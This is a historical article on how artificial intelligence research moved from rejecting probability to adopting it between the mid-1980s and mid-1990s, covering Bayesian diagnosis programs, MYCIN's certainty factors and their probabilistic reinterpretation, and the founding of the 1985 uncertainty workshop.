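# How artificial intelligence adopted probability, from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s

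## Why most AI researchers avoided probability before 1985

From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted probability as their standard tool for reasoning under uncertainty, after most of them had rejected it for years. In 1980 a typical AI researcher thought probability unsuitable for programs that had to reason like a doctor or an engineer. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls arriving at Stanford in the early 1980s, after six years of physics, and hearing "very clearly" that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. By 1995 a typical researcher started from probability and expected anyone who used something else to explain why. Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, a tutorial of the 1990s, started from formal probabilistic models, though he still called that choice "somewhat controversial".

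AI researchers in 1980 had reasons for avoiding probability, and some were good. Understanding them takes a little probability theory, which the example of a single patient can illustrate.

### One patient, worked through

A patient comes to hospital with sudden abdominal pain, and a surgeon wonders whether it is appendicitis. In this example, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, one in five such patients has appendicitis. That 20% is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence from this patient. It may be a frequency counted from hospital records or a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person believes something given what they know. Heckerman describes measuring such a belief with an imagined wheel of fortune that has part of its face shaded. The person adjusts the shading until the wheel seems just as likely to stop in the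 shaded part as the patient is to have appendicitis. The shaded fraction is the person's degree of belief.

The surgeon presses on the lower right of the abdomen and finds it tender. Suppose 80% of patients with appendicitis show this tenderness and 20% of those without it do. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, is 80 divided by 20, or 4. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and Bayes' rule then takes a very simple form:

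posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One quarter times 4 is 1, so the odds are now even and the posterior probability (the probability after the evidence) is 50%. The surgeon then notices guarding, a tensing of the abdominal muscles, which occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

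Whether a 75% chance of appendicitis is enough to operate depends on how good each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, operating is worth 90 if the patient has appendicitis and 70 if not, while waiting overnight is worth 70 if the patient has appendicitis and 100 if not. The expected utility of an action is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. Operating has an expected utility of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85, and waiting has one of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 100 = 77.5, so the surgeon should operate.

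Multiplying by the second likelihood ratio assumed that tenderness and guarding are conditionally independent given the disease. This means that once the surgeon knows whether the patient has appendicitis, finding tenderness does not change the probability of guarding. But if three quarters of tender patients guard, whether or not they have appendicitis, the assumption is false, even though the separate rates of 60% and 20% can stay the same. Guarding then adds no evidence once the surgeon has found tenderness, so the correct posterior is still 50%. The figure of 75% counted the same evidence twice. At 50%, operating scores 80 and waiting scores 85, so the false assumption leads the surgeon to operate when waiting is the better choice.

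The alternative to assuming independence is to write down the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values of the variables. Appendicitis, tenderness and guarding make eight combinations, and since the eight probabilities must add up to 1, seven numbers determine them all. For *n* yes-or-no variables, the joint distribution needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Ten variables need 1,023, twenty need more than a million, and thirty need more than a billion. The simple Bayes model avoids this by assuming that all findings are independent once the disease is known. With one disease and twenty findings, it needs a prior and two rates for each finding, 41 numbers in all, while the joint distribution needs 2,097,151. Szolovits reports that the assumption of a single disease and independent findings was nicknamed "Idiot Bayes" in medical computing, and says that the name refers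 to the simplicity of the method and not necessarily to its quality.

He also points out that a number of published papers missed a subtler assumption, that the 20% rate of tenderness among patients without appendicitis is constant. That rate is an average over patients with gallstones, blocked bowels and every other cause of pain, so it changes when another finding makes gallstones less likely. Conditional independence does not justify treating it as constant.

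### The case against probability

Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, dates the sustained attack on probability in AI to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who dismissed it in 1969 as "epistemologically inadequate". They were trying to express common-sense knowledge in logic, so that a program could work out what would follow from its actions. They called a notation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine could practically use it to express the facts they actually have. They accepted that any such notation would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence. They saw no clear way to do this for sentences containing "all" or "some" that would match how convinced people are of them. They also argued that the information needed to assign the numbers is not ordinarily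 available.

McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a telephone call. If someone looks up a number and dials it, a conversation normally follows. But the page may be missing from the directory, the exchange may have failed, or the other person may be ill. The list could go on, and nobody knows the probability of, say, a missing page. They suggested, very tentatively, that a program should hold the sentence "normally, the call succeeds" and conclude that the call would succeed as long as it knew of nothing to the contrary.

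This objection is strong if a probability has to be a counted frequency, but much weaker if it can be a degree of belief. Defenders of probability emphasized in the 1985 argument that a person can hold a degree of belief about a directory without having counted any directories. Treating probabilities as beliefs still left a practical worry about whether the numbers people gave would be any good.

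The size of the joint distribution made probability seem nearly impossible to use. According to Heckerman, the standard argument before 1985 was that no human could assess or reason about all the combinations of more than a dozen or so variables, and that the only way out was to assume independence where there was none. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall making the same argument in 1978. They write that most people took Bayesian probabilities as the norm but thought them impractical, because allowing fully for dependence would take vast numbers of joint probabilities even for a small diagnostic problem, and assuming independence everywhere "was clearly wrong".

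Szolovits and Pauker had also tried a middle way. They took the Present Illness Program, a diagnostic system that joined diseases and findings by causal and associational links, and tried to read the links as probabilities. They gave every item in the network a prior and every link a conditional probability, but the numbers over-constrained one another, and they could not find a consistent solution with the methods they tried. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who passed likelihood ratios through a network of rules, needed what Szolovits and Pauker call fudge factors to keep the estimates from contradicting one another. So probability required many numbers, and the numbers that experts supplied piece by piece were also inconsistent with one another.

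Computation was a separate obstacle. Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. With a joint distribution over thirty yes-or-no variables, a computer in the 1970s would have had to add up about 537 million entries to find the probability of one disease given one symptom. Researchers who thought this made probability hopeless were considering only two choices, the full joint distribution and the simple Bayes model. But most variables in a real problem have no direct bearing on most of the others, and Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, take advantage of this.

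Even a fast and accurate way to calculate probabilities would not have persuaded many AI researchers, because they did not think that experts calculate. They believed that an expert's knowledge consists of symbols and rules, such as "if this is present and that is absent, suspect the other". A program meant to perform like an expert should therefore hold the same rules and be able to recite them when a doctor asked for its reasons. Henrion's list of nine common objections to probability includes several of this kind: that probabilistic inference is hard to explain, that it cannot express the vagueness of ordinary words, that it does not distinguish reasons for a conclusion from reasons against it, and that "it is not how humans reason".

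### The programs that used probability anyway

Doctors and engineers had meanwhile been building successful diagnostic programs on Bayes' rule for years. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) reported a program that diagnosed heart defects present from birth as accurately as an experienced specialist. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described a program that also chose which tests to run.

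Their program had three parts. An information structure held the prior probabilities of the diseases, the probability of each sign or symptom given each disease, and the costs of tests and mistakes. An inference function applied Bayes' rule to each new finding. A test selection function used expected utility to choose the next step. For each available test, it updated the probabilities under every possible result and calculated the cost of the best decision that would follow. It weighted these costs by the probability of each result, added the cost of the test, and compared the total with the cost of stopping at once. If no test lowered the expected cost, the program gave a diagnosis. Opposite mistakes could have different costs. Borst (1999), in a commentary also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, cites a penalty of 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for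 the reverse.

For congenital heart disease, the program covered 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms. If each finding is a yes or a no, the simple Bayes model needs about 2,000 probabilities, and the full joint distribution needs about five billion billion. *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (Gorry, 1972) includes a session in which the probability of one defect was 0.03 early on. It rose to 0.43 after two further findings, a heart murmur and a leftward axis on the electrocardiogram, and to 0.71 after a second murmur, and the program recommended that diagnosis. Gorry reports that the program performed as well as an expert on these heart defects and as well as an experienced radiologist on bone tumours.

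The amount of available data limited this. When Borst reviewed the published results, he found that the program had given the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.69 for diseases with more than ten cases, but only 0.26 for rarer ones. He allows that the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the program had data on too few patients with the rare diseases.

For a third problem, acute kidney failure, Gorry used a specialist's opinions instead of data for every probability. The utilities came from the specialist's choices between a certain outcome and a lottery over two others. Across fifteen diseases, the program matched kidney specialists' decisions on diagnosis and treatment in more than 90% of the test cases. When Gorry gave it the judgements of each of two experts in turn, its decisions agreed with that expert's more closely than the other expert's did.

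The best-known trial took place at the General Infirmary in Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues applied Bayes' rule to acute abdominal pain. Over eleven months in 1971 they entered the findings on 304 emergency patients into a computer and kept its answers from the surgeons treating them. The program's leading diagnosis matched the final one, which usually came from the operation, in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%. A program that always answered "nothing specific wrong" would have scored 49%. In other respects the comparison put the computer at a disadvantage. It worked from the notes of the registrar, a surgeon still in training, while the senior clinician often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as failures eight patients whose conditions were not on the program's list.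 The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. Surgeons who followed it exactly would have performed six unnecessary operations, while the surgeons in the trial performed more than twenty.

The Leeds group also tried replacing the probabilities counted from patient records with clinicians' own estimates, and the program became significantly worse, as Hasman describes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. The kidney program had done very well on opinion alone, but it was judged by whether it reproduced experts' decisions, and experts' numbers may do that well while being wrong about the patients. The Leeds program was judged against what the surgeon found. Its result gave evidence to anyone who already doubted that people could supply good probabilities.

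### Why these results did not persuade AI

Even in hospitals, the programs made less progress than their scores would suggest. Hasman notes that the Leeds system needed five minutes of a clinician's time for each patient, far too long for someone who sees fifteen or twenty a day. It was also hard to move to another hospital, where a different mix of patients might change the priors, and doctors might use the same word for a different sign, which would change the conditional probabilities. With training and care it could be made to work elsewhere, and in a later British study of 16,737 patients diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65%. Attempts to extend it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed. Good scores also gave researchers little reason to favour Bayesian methods, because by the early 1970s, according to Hasman, people in the field could see that a program's performance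 depended more on the relevance of its data than on the choice of technique.

AI researchers could accept the Leeds figures and still consider them irrelevant. Acute abdominal pain has seven likely diagnoses, and a patient seldom has two at once, so it suits the simple Bayes model about as well as any problem could. Borst writes that in other settings, a patient with two diseases fits neither disease's profile well, and the model counts findings that tend to occur together as if they were separate.

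Gorry's turn away from probability is the most instructive example. In 1972 he wrote that his evaluations had been "strongly biased in favor of the program", because they covered only a few rigidly defined diseases and a limited choice of tests, which made it easy to search through the possibilities. Among the failures he reexamined was a patient whose kidney inflammation had caused severe high blood pressure, which it rarely does. The program diagnosed the inflammation correctly and chose the same treatment for it as the doctors did, but unlike them it did not treat the blood pressure. Another problem was that blood in the urine is an important sign of kidney disease, except in a patient with a catheter, who will usually have it anyway. Each of these problems was easy to fix, but he worried about how many more there would be.

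So he spent several months questioning two kidney specialists about their knowledge. They relied on many remembered facts and small procedures, which led them directly to a few likely diagnoses without a search. They could state a piece of this knowledge clearly when it was relevant, but much of it emerged only when he or his program made a mistake. His Bayesian program had no good way to represent such knowledge. He could either adjust the probabilities until the program reached the conclusion the specialist could have stated directly, or rewrite the code. He concluded that decision analysis, the method of weighing actions by expected utility, suited small, well-defined choices but could not be the sole basis of a program for a field like kidney disease. He began a new program, using ideas and tools from MIT's AI laboratory, that accepted statements such as "if hematuria is gross then red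 blood cell casts are very likely" (hematuria is blood in the urine). This was an early step towards rule-based expert systems, which reason by chaining if-then rules obtained from human experts.

He was right that it was hard to add knowledge to the programs of 1972 one piece at a time, but probability was not necessarily to blame. The simple Bayes model cannot represent a catheter as a cause of blood in the urine, but a probability model with a variable for the catheter and an arrow from it to the blood in the urine can. Nobody in AI then had a convenient way to write such a model down.

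Researchers who dropped probability still needed to express doubt, because the specialists' rules included phrases such as "very likely". They developed several substitutes. Certainty factors, from the medical expert system MYCIN, are numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how much a piece of evidence lowers or raises belief in a hypothesis. Belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, give weight to sets of possibilities, which distinguishes knowing nothing about a question from thinking the odds are even. Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth, to handle vague concepts such as "tall". Non-monotonic logic uses no numbers and lets a program draw a conclusion by default, then withdraw it if a new fact undermines it.

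## MYCIN's certainty factors and their hidden probability model

MYCIN, the best-known rule-based expert system, advised doctors on diagnosing and treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote it at Stanford in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and several specialists in infectious disease. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 some years later. One rule might conclude that the infecting organism is *Staphylococcus* if it is gram-positive (it keeps a violet stain) and grows in clumps.

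Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recall that the specialists qualified their rules with phrases such as "lends credence to". The group first meant to attach a probability to each conclusion and combine the probabilities by Bayes' rule, as most diagnostic programs of the time did. But Heckerman, in the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted to avoid the simple Bayes model's assumptions because they were often false. Some of the group also wanted specialists to supply only one number with each rule, whereas Bayes' rule needs at least two. And they wanted rules to be modular, so that anyone could add one without revising the others.

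Members of Shortliffe's thesis committee, including the philosopher Patrick Suppes, pressed him to give the numbers a formal meaning. He spent months reading statistics and the philosophy of science, especially confirmation theory, which concerns how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Support is different from probability. If a disease has a probability of 0.7, its absence must have a probability of 0.3, but a finding that supports the disease with strength 0.7 does not also support its absence with strength 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan published their measure of support, the certainty factor, in 1975.

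### From a rule to a conclusion

For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*, Shortliffe and Buchanan defined the certainty factor, in slightly simplified form, as follows:

If *e* raises the probability of *h*: CF = (P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*))

If *e* lowers the probability of *h*: CF = (P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / P(*h*)

A positive factor is the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. In the appendicitis example, tenderness raised the probability from 20% to 50%. This removed 30 of the 80 points of doubt, so its certainty factor is 0.375. A finding that lowered the probability from 20% to 5% would remove three quarters of the existing belief, for a factor of −0.75.

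When the prior is very small, the factor almost equals the posterior. Evidence that raises a probability from 1% to 50% has a factor of 0.495. Shortliffe and Buchanan used this to justify leaving priors out of the program, because each organism has a small prior when many could be responsible and nothing is yet known about the patient. They later acknowledged that the argument does not cover MYCIN's yes-or-no questions, because one of the two answers must have a prior of at least one half.

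Heckerman illustrates the arithmetic with a Mr Holmes, whose neighbour Dr Watson telephones to say that a burglar alarm is sounding at Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so the rule "if Watson calls, then the alarm is sounding" has a certainty factor of only 0.5. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, then reports the same thing, and her rule has a factor of 0.9. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN adds their factors and subtracts the product:

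0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

Watson's call removes half the doubt that the alarm is sounding, and Mrs Gibbons's call removes 90% of what remains. That leaves 5% of the doubt, so the two calls have a combined factor of 0.95. A third rule, "if the alarm is sounding, then there is a burglary", has a factor of 0.99. MYCIN multiplies factors along a chain of rules, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94.

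MYCIN uses the smallest certainty factor among a rule's conditions if all of them must hold, and the largest if any one is enough. It ignores a condition whose factor is 0.2 or less. The group added this cut-off to stop the program from pursuing weak lines of reasoning and asking the doctor pointless questions.

The original program kept separate totals for the evidence in favour of a hypothesis and the evidence against it, and subtracted one from the other at the end. This sometimes led it to wrong conclusions. Suppose eight or nine rules, with factors between 0.4 and 0.8, together bring the support for an organism to 0.999, and then a single rule counts against it with 0.8. The difference is 0.199, just below the cut-off, so one contrary rule cancelled all the others. Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula in about 1977. When the factors have opposite signs, the new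 version divides their sum by 1 minus the smaller of the two, ignoring signs:

(0.999 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.199 / 0.2 ≈ 0.99

The new formula still gives a weak result when the evidence is almost evenly balanced. For example, 0.55 against 0.5 gives 0.1. The formula also let MYCIN store one running total for each hypothesis instead of two.

### How much the numbers mattered

The group argued about what a certainty factor meant. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, gave some of them factors as small as 0.05, expecting several weak clues to add up to a useful one. Bill Clancey, a student on the project, objected by email that nobody had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. He also worried that if the group adjusted such small numbers to improve the program's results, the rules would no longer be independent pieces of knowledge. Jan Aikins, another member,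 doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without upsetting Yu's system. She also warned that if the group defined the numbers strictly, specialists elsewhere would disagree with them.

The factors also reflected more than the evidence. One rule made MYCIN consider the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in a patient with burns. Other organisms also infect burns, but *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the specialists gave it extra weight to ensure that the program considered it. In decision theory, that weight belongs in the utilities, not the probabilities. The factors were ambiguous too, because 0.2 could mean either that the evidence raised the probability a little or that the specialist was unsure of the rule.

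In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's advice depended on the exact values of its rules' certainty factors. They ran the ten meningitis cases from the program's formal evaluation with the factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. With five steps, every factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and with two steps it became 0, 0.5 or 1. For each scale they counted how many cases ended with a different list of likely organisms, and how many with a different choice of drugs.

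| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different organism list | Cases with a different therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Buchanan and Shortliffe concluded that the rules were not finely tuned and did not need to be. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so it seldom had to combine many certainty factors. The therapy changed less than the diagnosis because one drug often covers several organisms. If doctors had used MYCIN only to name the organisms, its answer would have changed in half the cases on the three-step scale.

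The experiment weakened the main argument for certainty factors, that MYCIN performed very well. With only four possible values for a factor, the program still recommended the same therapy in nine cases out of ten, so its good advice was little evidence that the numbers, or the calculations that used them, were right. The medical knowledge in the rules could account for most of MYCIN's success. However, the experiment used only ten cases from one part of medicine, and it varied the numbers on the rules but not the formulas for combining them.

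### Independence under another name

*Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams 1976), by J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, had already shown that MYCIN's formula for combining findings that all support or all oppose a hypothesis follows from probability theory if the findings are independent. The algebra is simplest for evidence against a hypothesis. Disbelief is the fraction by which a finding lowers the probability, so a finding that halves the probability of a disease has a disbelief of 0.5. If a second finding halves it again, and the two are independent both among all patients and among patients with the disease, a quarter of the original probability remains and the disbelief is 0.75. MYCIN's formula gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Evidence in favour works in the same way, applied to the probability that the disease is absent.

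The designers had therefore kept the independence assumption, in a stronger form than most users of Bayes' rule, who assumed independence only within each disease and not among all patients. Adams showed that this assumption tightly limits the certainty factors. Suppose a disease has a prior of 1 in 11 and a finding supports it with a factor of 0.7. The finding raises the probability to 8 in 11. An independent second finding can add at most the remaining three elevenths, which limits its factor to about 0.04. If one finding proves the disease, no independent finding can have any diagnostic value. Nobody had told the specialists to respect such limits, and they could easily have put 0.7 on both rules.

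Adams also found that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose the same evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, while the second's is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. MYCIN used certainty factors to decide which organisms to treat, so it could favor a less probable organism over a more probable one. This would not happen if all organisms had equal priors, but some are more common than others.

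Multiplying along a chain of inferences was harder to justify. Adams showed that multiplying ordinary probabilities this way is correct if everyone with the final condition also has the intermediate one, and everyone with the intermediate condition also shows the evidence. Even under those conditions, MYCIN's rule of multiplying certainty factors did not follow from probability theory. He thought MYCIN had succeeded because its chains were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected the model to do worse in many other fields.

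Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted much of this. In January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, Shortliffe had written an internal memo that made several of the same points and described five alternative models, of which he favoured one that added prior probabilities to the certainty factors. The group never built it, partly for lack of time, but mostly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred a method that needed one number per rule to a sounder one that needed two or more from specialists. When Suppes asked whether the model described how doctors think or how they ought to think, they had answered that it did neither, and that they wanted a program that doctors could understand and that made decisions as good as an expert's. They agreed with Adams that if MYCIN had had to pick a single best diagnosis instead of a group of leading ones, there would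 have been reason to doubt it.

This is a reasonable defence of MYCIN, but it does not extend to other programs that borrowed the method. The group had turned MYCIN into EMYCIN, a general tool for building expert systems on other subjects, and certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Systems with longer chains of rules, or many rules for each conclusion, did not necessarily meet the conditions that had protected MYCIN. The combined factor also climbs quickly towards 1 as rules accumulate, even if each rule is weak. Ten rules with factors of 0.2 combine to give 0.89.

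### A likelihood ratio in disguise

MYCIN's designers had hoped its rules would be modular, meaning that a rule's certainty factor would be the same whatever else the program already knew. Horvitz and Heckerman (1985), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the definition of the certainty factor contradicts this, even when the findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and given its absence. Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman were then graduate students at Stanford, in the department where Shortliffe worked.

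Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 99. The finding raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:1, so the posterior is 50% and the certainty factor is about 0.5. If the doctor has already seen another finding that is just as strong, the same finding raises the probability from 50% to 99%, and by definition its certainty factor is now 0.98. But each MYCIN rule stores only one certainty factor. If both rules carry 0.5, MYCIN combines them into 0.75. That corresponds to a probability of about 75%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 99%.

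Horvitz and Heckerman also criticized the claim that a certainty factor is close to the posterior when the prior is small. If the factor equals the posterior and must also be the same whatever evidence came before, then earlier evidence cannot affect belief. They reported that the confusion had affected MYCIN itself, because its developers had asked specialists for absolute beliefs and then combined the answers as if they were changes in belief. INTERNIST-1, a large diagnostic program for internal medicine, had the same flaw with a different scoring system.

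Heckerman found a way to repair the definition. In early 1985, while he was a teaching assistant for Shortliffe's course, he heard Shortliffe explain the model and suspected that certainty factors might be a transformation of some probabilistic quantity. Heckerman writes in his memoir that he tried the likelihood ratio that night and it worked. He was nervous about showing the result to Shortliffe, who responded with great interest and gave him papers to read.

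Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) set aside the original definition and started from the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted certainty factors to have. The order in which evidence arrives should not matter. A factor of 0 should change nothing, equal and opposite factors should cancel, and factors of 1 and −1 should prove and disprove the hypothesis. Each factor should also be modular. Heckerman showed that under the original definition, the result depends on the order of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 40%, and one finding has a factor of 0.7 and another has a factor of −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If the unfavourable one comes first, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. The definition measures gains as a fraction of the distance to 1 and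 losses as a fraction of the distance to 0, so the size of each change depends on the starting probability.

Likelihood ratios do not have this problem, because they multiply the odds and multiplication gives the same answer in any order. They run from zero to infinity, so they need converting to the scale from −1 to 1. Heckerman found infinitely many conversions that meet all the requirements. If λ is the likelihood ratio, one of them is:

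CF = (λ − 1) / λ, if λ is at least 1

CF = λ − 1, if λ is less than 1

With this conversion, MYCIN's revised formula for combining rules is exactly Bayes' rule for conditionally independent evidence. Watson's factor of 0.5 is a likelihood ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 is a ratio of 10. Their product is 20, which converts back to 19/20, or 0.95, the same total as before. The conversion also explains van Melle's repair, which he made to stop the program from making foolish inferences. A factor of 0.999 is a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and −0.8 is a ratio of 0.2, so the combined ratio is 200, a factor of 0.995. The old formula's answer of 0.199 corresponds to a ratio of only 1.25.

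The conversion also shows that a hypothesis with a high certainty factor can still be improbable. The factor of 0.94 for a burglary at Holmes's house multiplies the odds by about 16. If the probability of a burglary was 1 in 10,000 before the calls, it is only about 16 in 10,000 after them.

The chaining formula did not fit so well. In another example, extroverts are more likely to do social work, with a factor of 0.4, and a liking for solo backpacking trips counts against being an extrovert, with a factor of −0.5. For someone who likes such trips, MYCIN leaves the belief that they do social work unchanged, because its formula treats any negative support for a rule's condition as zero. But if extroverts are more likely to do social work, evidence that someone is not an extrovert should lower that belief. Heckerman's version gives −0.2, but it needs a second number for each rule, for the effect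 when the condition is false.

In *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (1986), Heckerman asked whether some other quantity could do the same job. He assumed that degrees of belief are probabilities, that a single number measures each change in belief, and that two successive changes combine into one. He also required that when findings are conditionally independent, the number for one should not depend on the others. Only the likelihood ratio, or a quantity that always rises and falls with it, satisfies these conditions. He hoped that people who disliked the result would say which condition they rejected. A supporter of belief functions, for example, could deny that one number is enough to express a belief. Heckerman did not present the result as proof that everyone must use likelihood ratios.

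### Rules that depend on one another

The repaired certainty factor needs findings to be conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The simple Bayes model needs them to be independent given each disease, which is easier to satisfy. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an unknown aircraft from its speed, fuselage size and heat plume. These clues might well be independent for each type of aircraft. But "not a Boeing 747" covers every other type, and a high speed makes the fast military ones more likely, which changes what heat plume to expect. With three or more possible answers, the certainty factor's assumptions are almost impossible to satisfy, even when those of the simple Bayes model hold. Certainty factors could do better than the simple Bayes model in one respect, because a chain of rules could represent that both neighbours were responding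 to the same alarm. In the published version of his 1985 paper, Heckerman adds that the rules must also form a tree, which MYCIN's did not.

The deeper difficulty was modularity. In logic, if two lines are parallel, it follows that they never meet, however anyone found out that they are parallel and whatever else is true. With uncertain rules, both can matter. Suppose Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, turns on the radio and hears that there has been one. He should now be more confident that the alarm sounded and less worried about a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. But in a rule-based system, the earthquake supports "the alarm is sounding", which supports "burglary", so the certainty factor for a burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99. The probabilities Heckerman gives for the story imply that the chance of a burglary instead falls from about 16 in 10,000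 to about 6 in 10,000.

If a programmer added a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, the radio report would make Holmes less worried about burglars even if nobody had telephoned, when it should make no difference. The only complete solution within the system is to write a separate rule for every combination of calls and news reports, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no observation.

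Evidence with a common source causes a different error. In an example from Henrion, radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands of people have died at Chernobyl. Three independent reports would be strong evidence, but if all three came from the same telephone interview, they should count for little more than one. MYCIN's formula gives the same total in both cases. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) concluded that the restrictions modularity places on rules rarely hold in practice.

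Certainty factors also forced specialists to reason from symptom to disease. According to Heckerman, doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom. That figure is also more stable, because the probability of a disease given a symptom changes with how common the disease and the symptom's other possible causes are.

In 1992 Shortliffe joined his former student Heckerman in recommending Bayesian networks as a replacement for certainty factors. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* reviewed the history and faults of the certainty-factor model and compared it with the Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between variables that looks much like a set of chained rules but represents a joint distribution. An expert can draw the arrows from cause to effect and decide which variables are independent, whereas MYCIN's formulas imposed independence assumptions automatically.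 Heckerman and Shortliffe judged that Bayesian networks overcame many of the limitations of certainty factors and were "a promising approach to the practical construction of expert systems".

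## The 1985 argument over whether probability was enough

Heckerman first presented his reinterpretation of certainty factors in the summer of 1985, at a new workshop in Los Angeles on probability and uncertainty in AI. Some participants went much further than he did. They argued that probability was all a program needed to reason under uncertainty, and that certainty factors, belief functions and fuzzy logic solved problems that did not exist.

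### How the dispute became public

Ray Solomonoff had worked on a probabilistic theory of prediction since 1960. In a 2003 lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he said that "about 1984" the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) voted that probability was "in no way relevant" to the field. He said a protest group then formed and held the workshop the next year.

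Other accounts describe an argument but no vote. *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Kanal and Lemmer, 1986), the book that came out of the workshop, traces the argument to a panel discussion at the 1984 AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, which showed how widely ideas about uncertainty differed. John Lemmer wanted the two sides to keep talking, and Peter Cheeseman, a researcher at SRI International in California, helped him set up the workshop. Heckerman remembers a debate that Cheeseman and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had started at that conference. Tod Levitt, who had written a chapter of the book, replied with his own short history when the blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) repeated Solomonoff's story, and he did not mention a vote either.

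Solomonoff was speaking almost twenty years later, and he wrongly placed the workshop at an AAAI meeting. It accompanied the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Someone in Austin may have asked for a show of hands, but a formal decision by the association seems unlikely.

He was right about the mood, though. In *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, Parsons (1994), who did not count himself a probabilist, wrote that the founders felt the rest of AI was not giving them a fair hearing. In *Reflections about Judea Pearl and his Contributions*, Horvitz (2012) recalls learning as a new graduate student that the AI community treated uncertainty as a nuisance and probability as "a foreign antigen". Many saw probabilistic methods as a throwback to the heavy number-crunching of operations research, with little relevance to how people reason with symbols. Several thousand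 people came to IJCAI that summer, when industry was excited about rule-based systems. Pearl hosted the much smaller workshop at UCLA, where he drew several diagrams on a blackboard and spoke passionately about "networks of belief".

The date of the first Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence is unclear. Kanal and Lemmer's *Proceedings of the First Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (1985)*, which went online in 2013, gives 10 to 12 July, and Horvitz also says July. But the meeting accompanied IJCAI-85, which *Machine learning at IJCAI-85*, by Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, dates to August.

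The organisers also invited their opponents. The online catalogue ML Anthology lists 37 papers from the first meeting, including a "negative view" of probability by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, and a paper on belief functions by Glenn Shafer, who had developed them. The workshop became the annual meeting on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI).

### Cheeseman's defence

Cheeseman made the boldest case for probability in *In Defense of Probability*, a paper for the 1985 IJCAI. His title echoed *In Defence of Logic*, in which Patrick Hayes had argued in 1977 that AI's new languages for representing knowledge were mostly logic in another notation. Cheeseman thought the new theories of uncertainty were just as unnecessary. He wrote that probability was three centuries old and sufficient, and that its supposed difficulties "exist only in the minds of their inventors".

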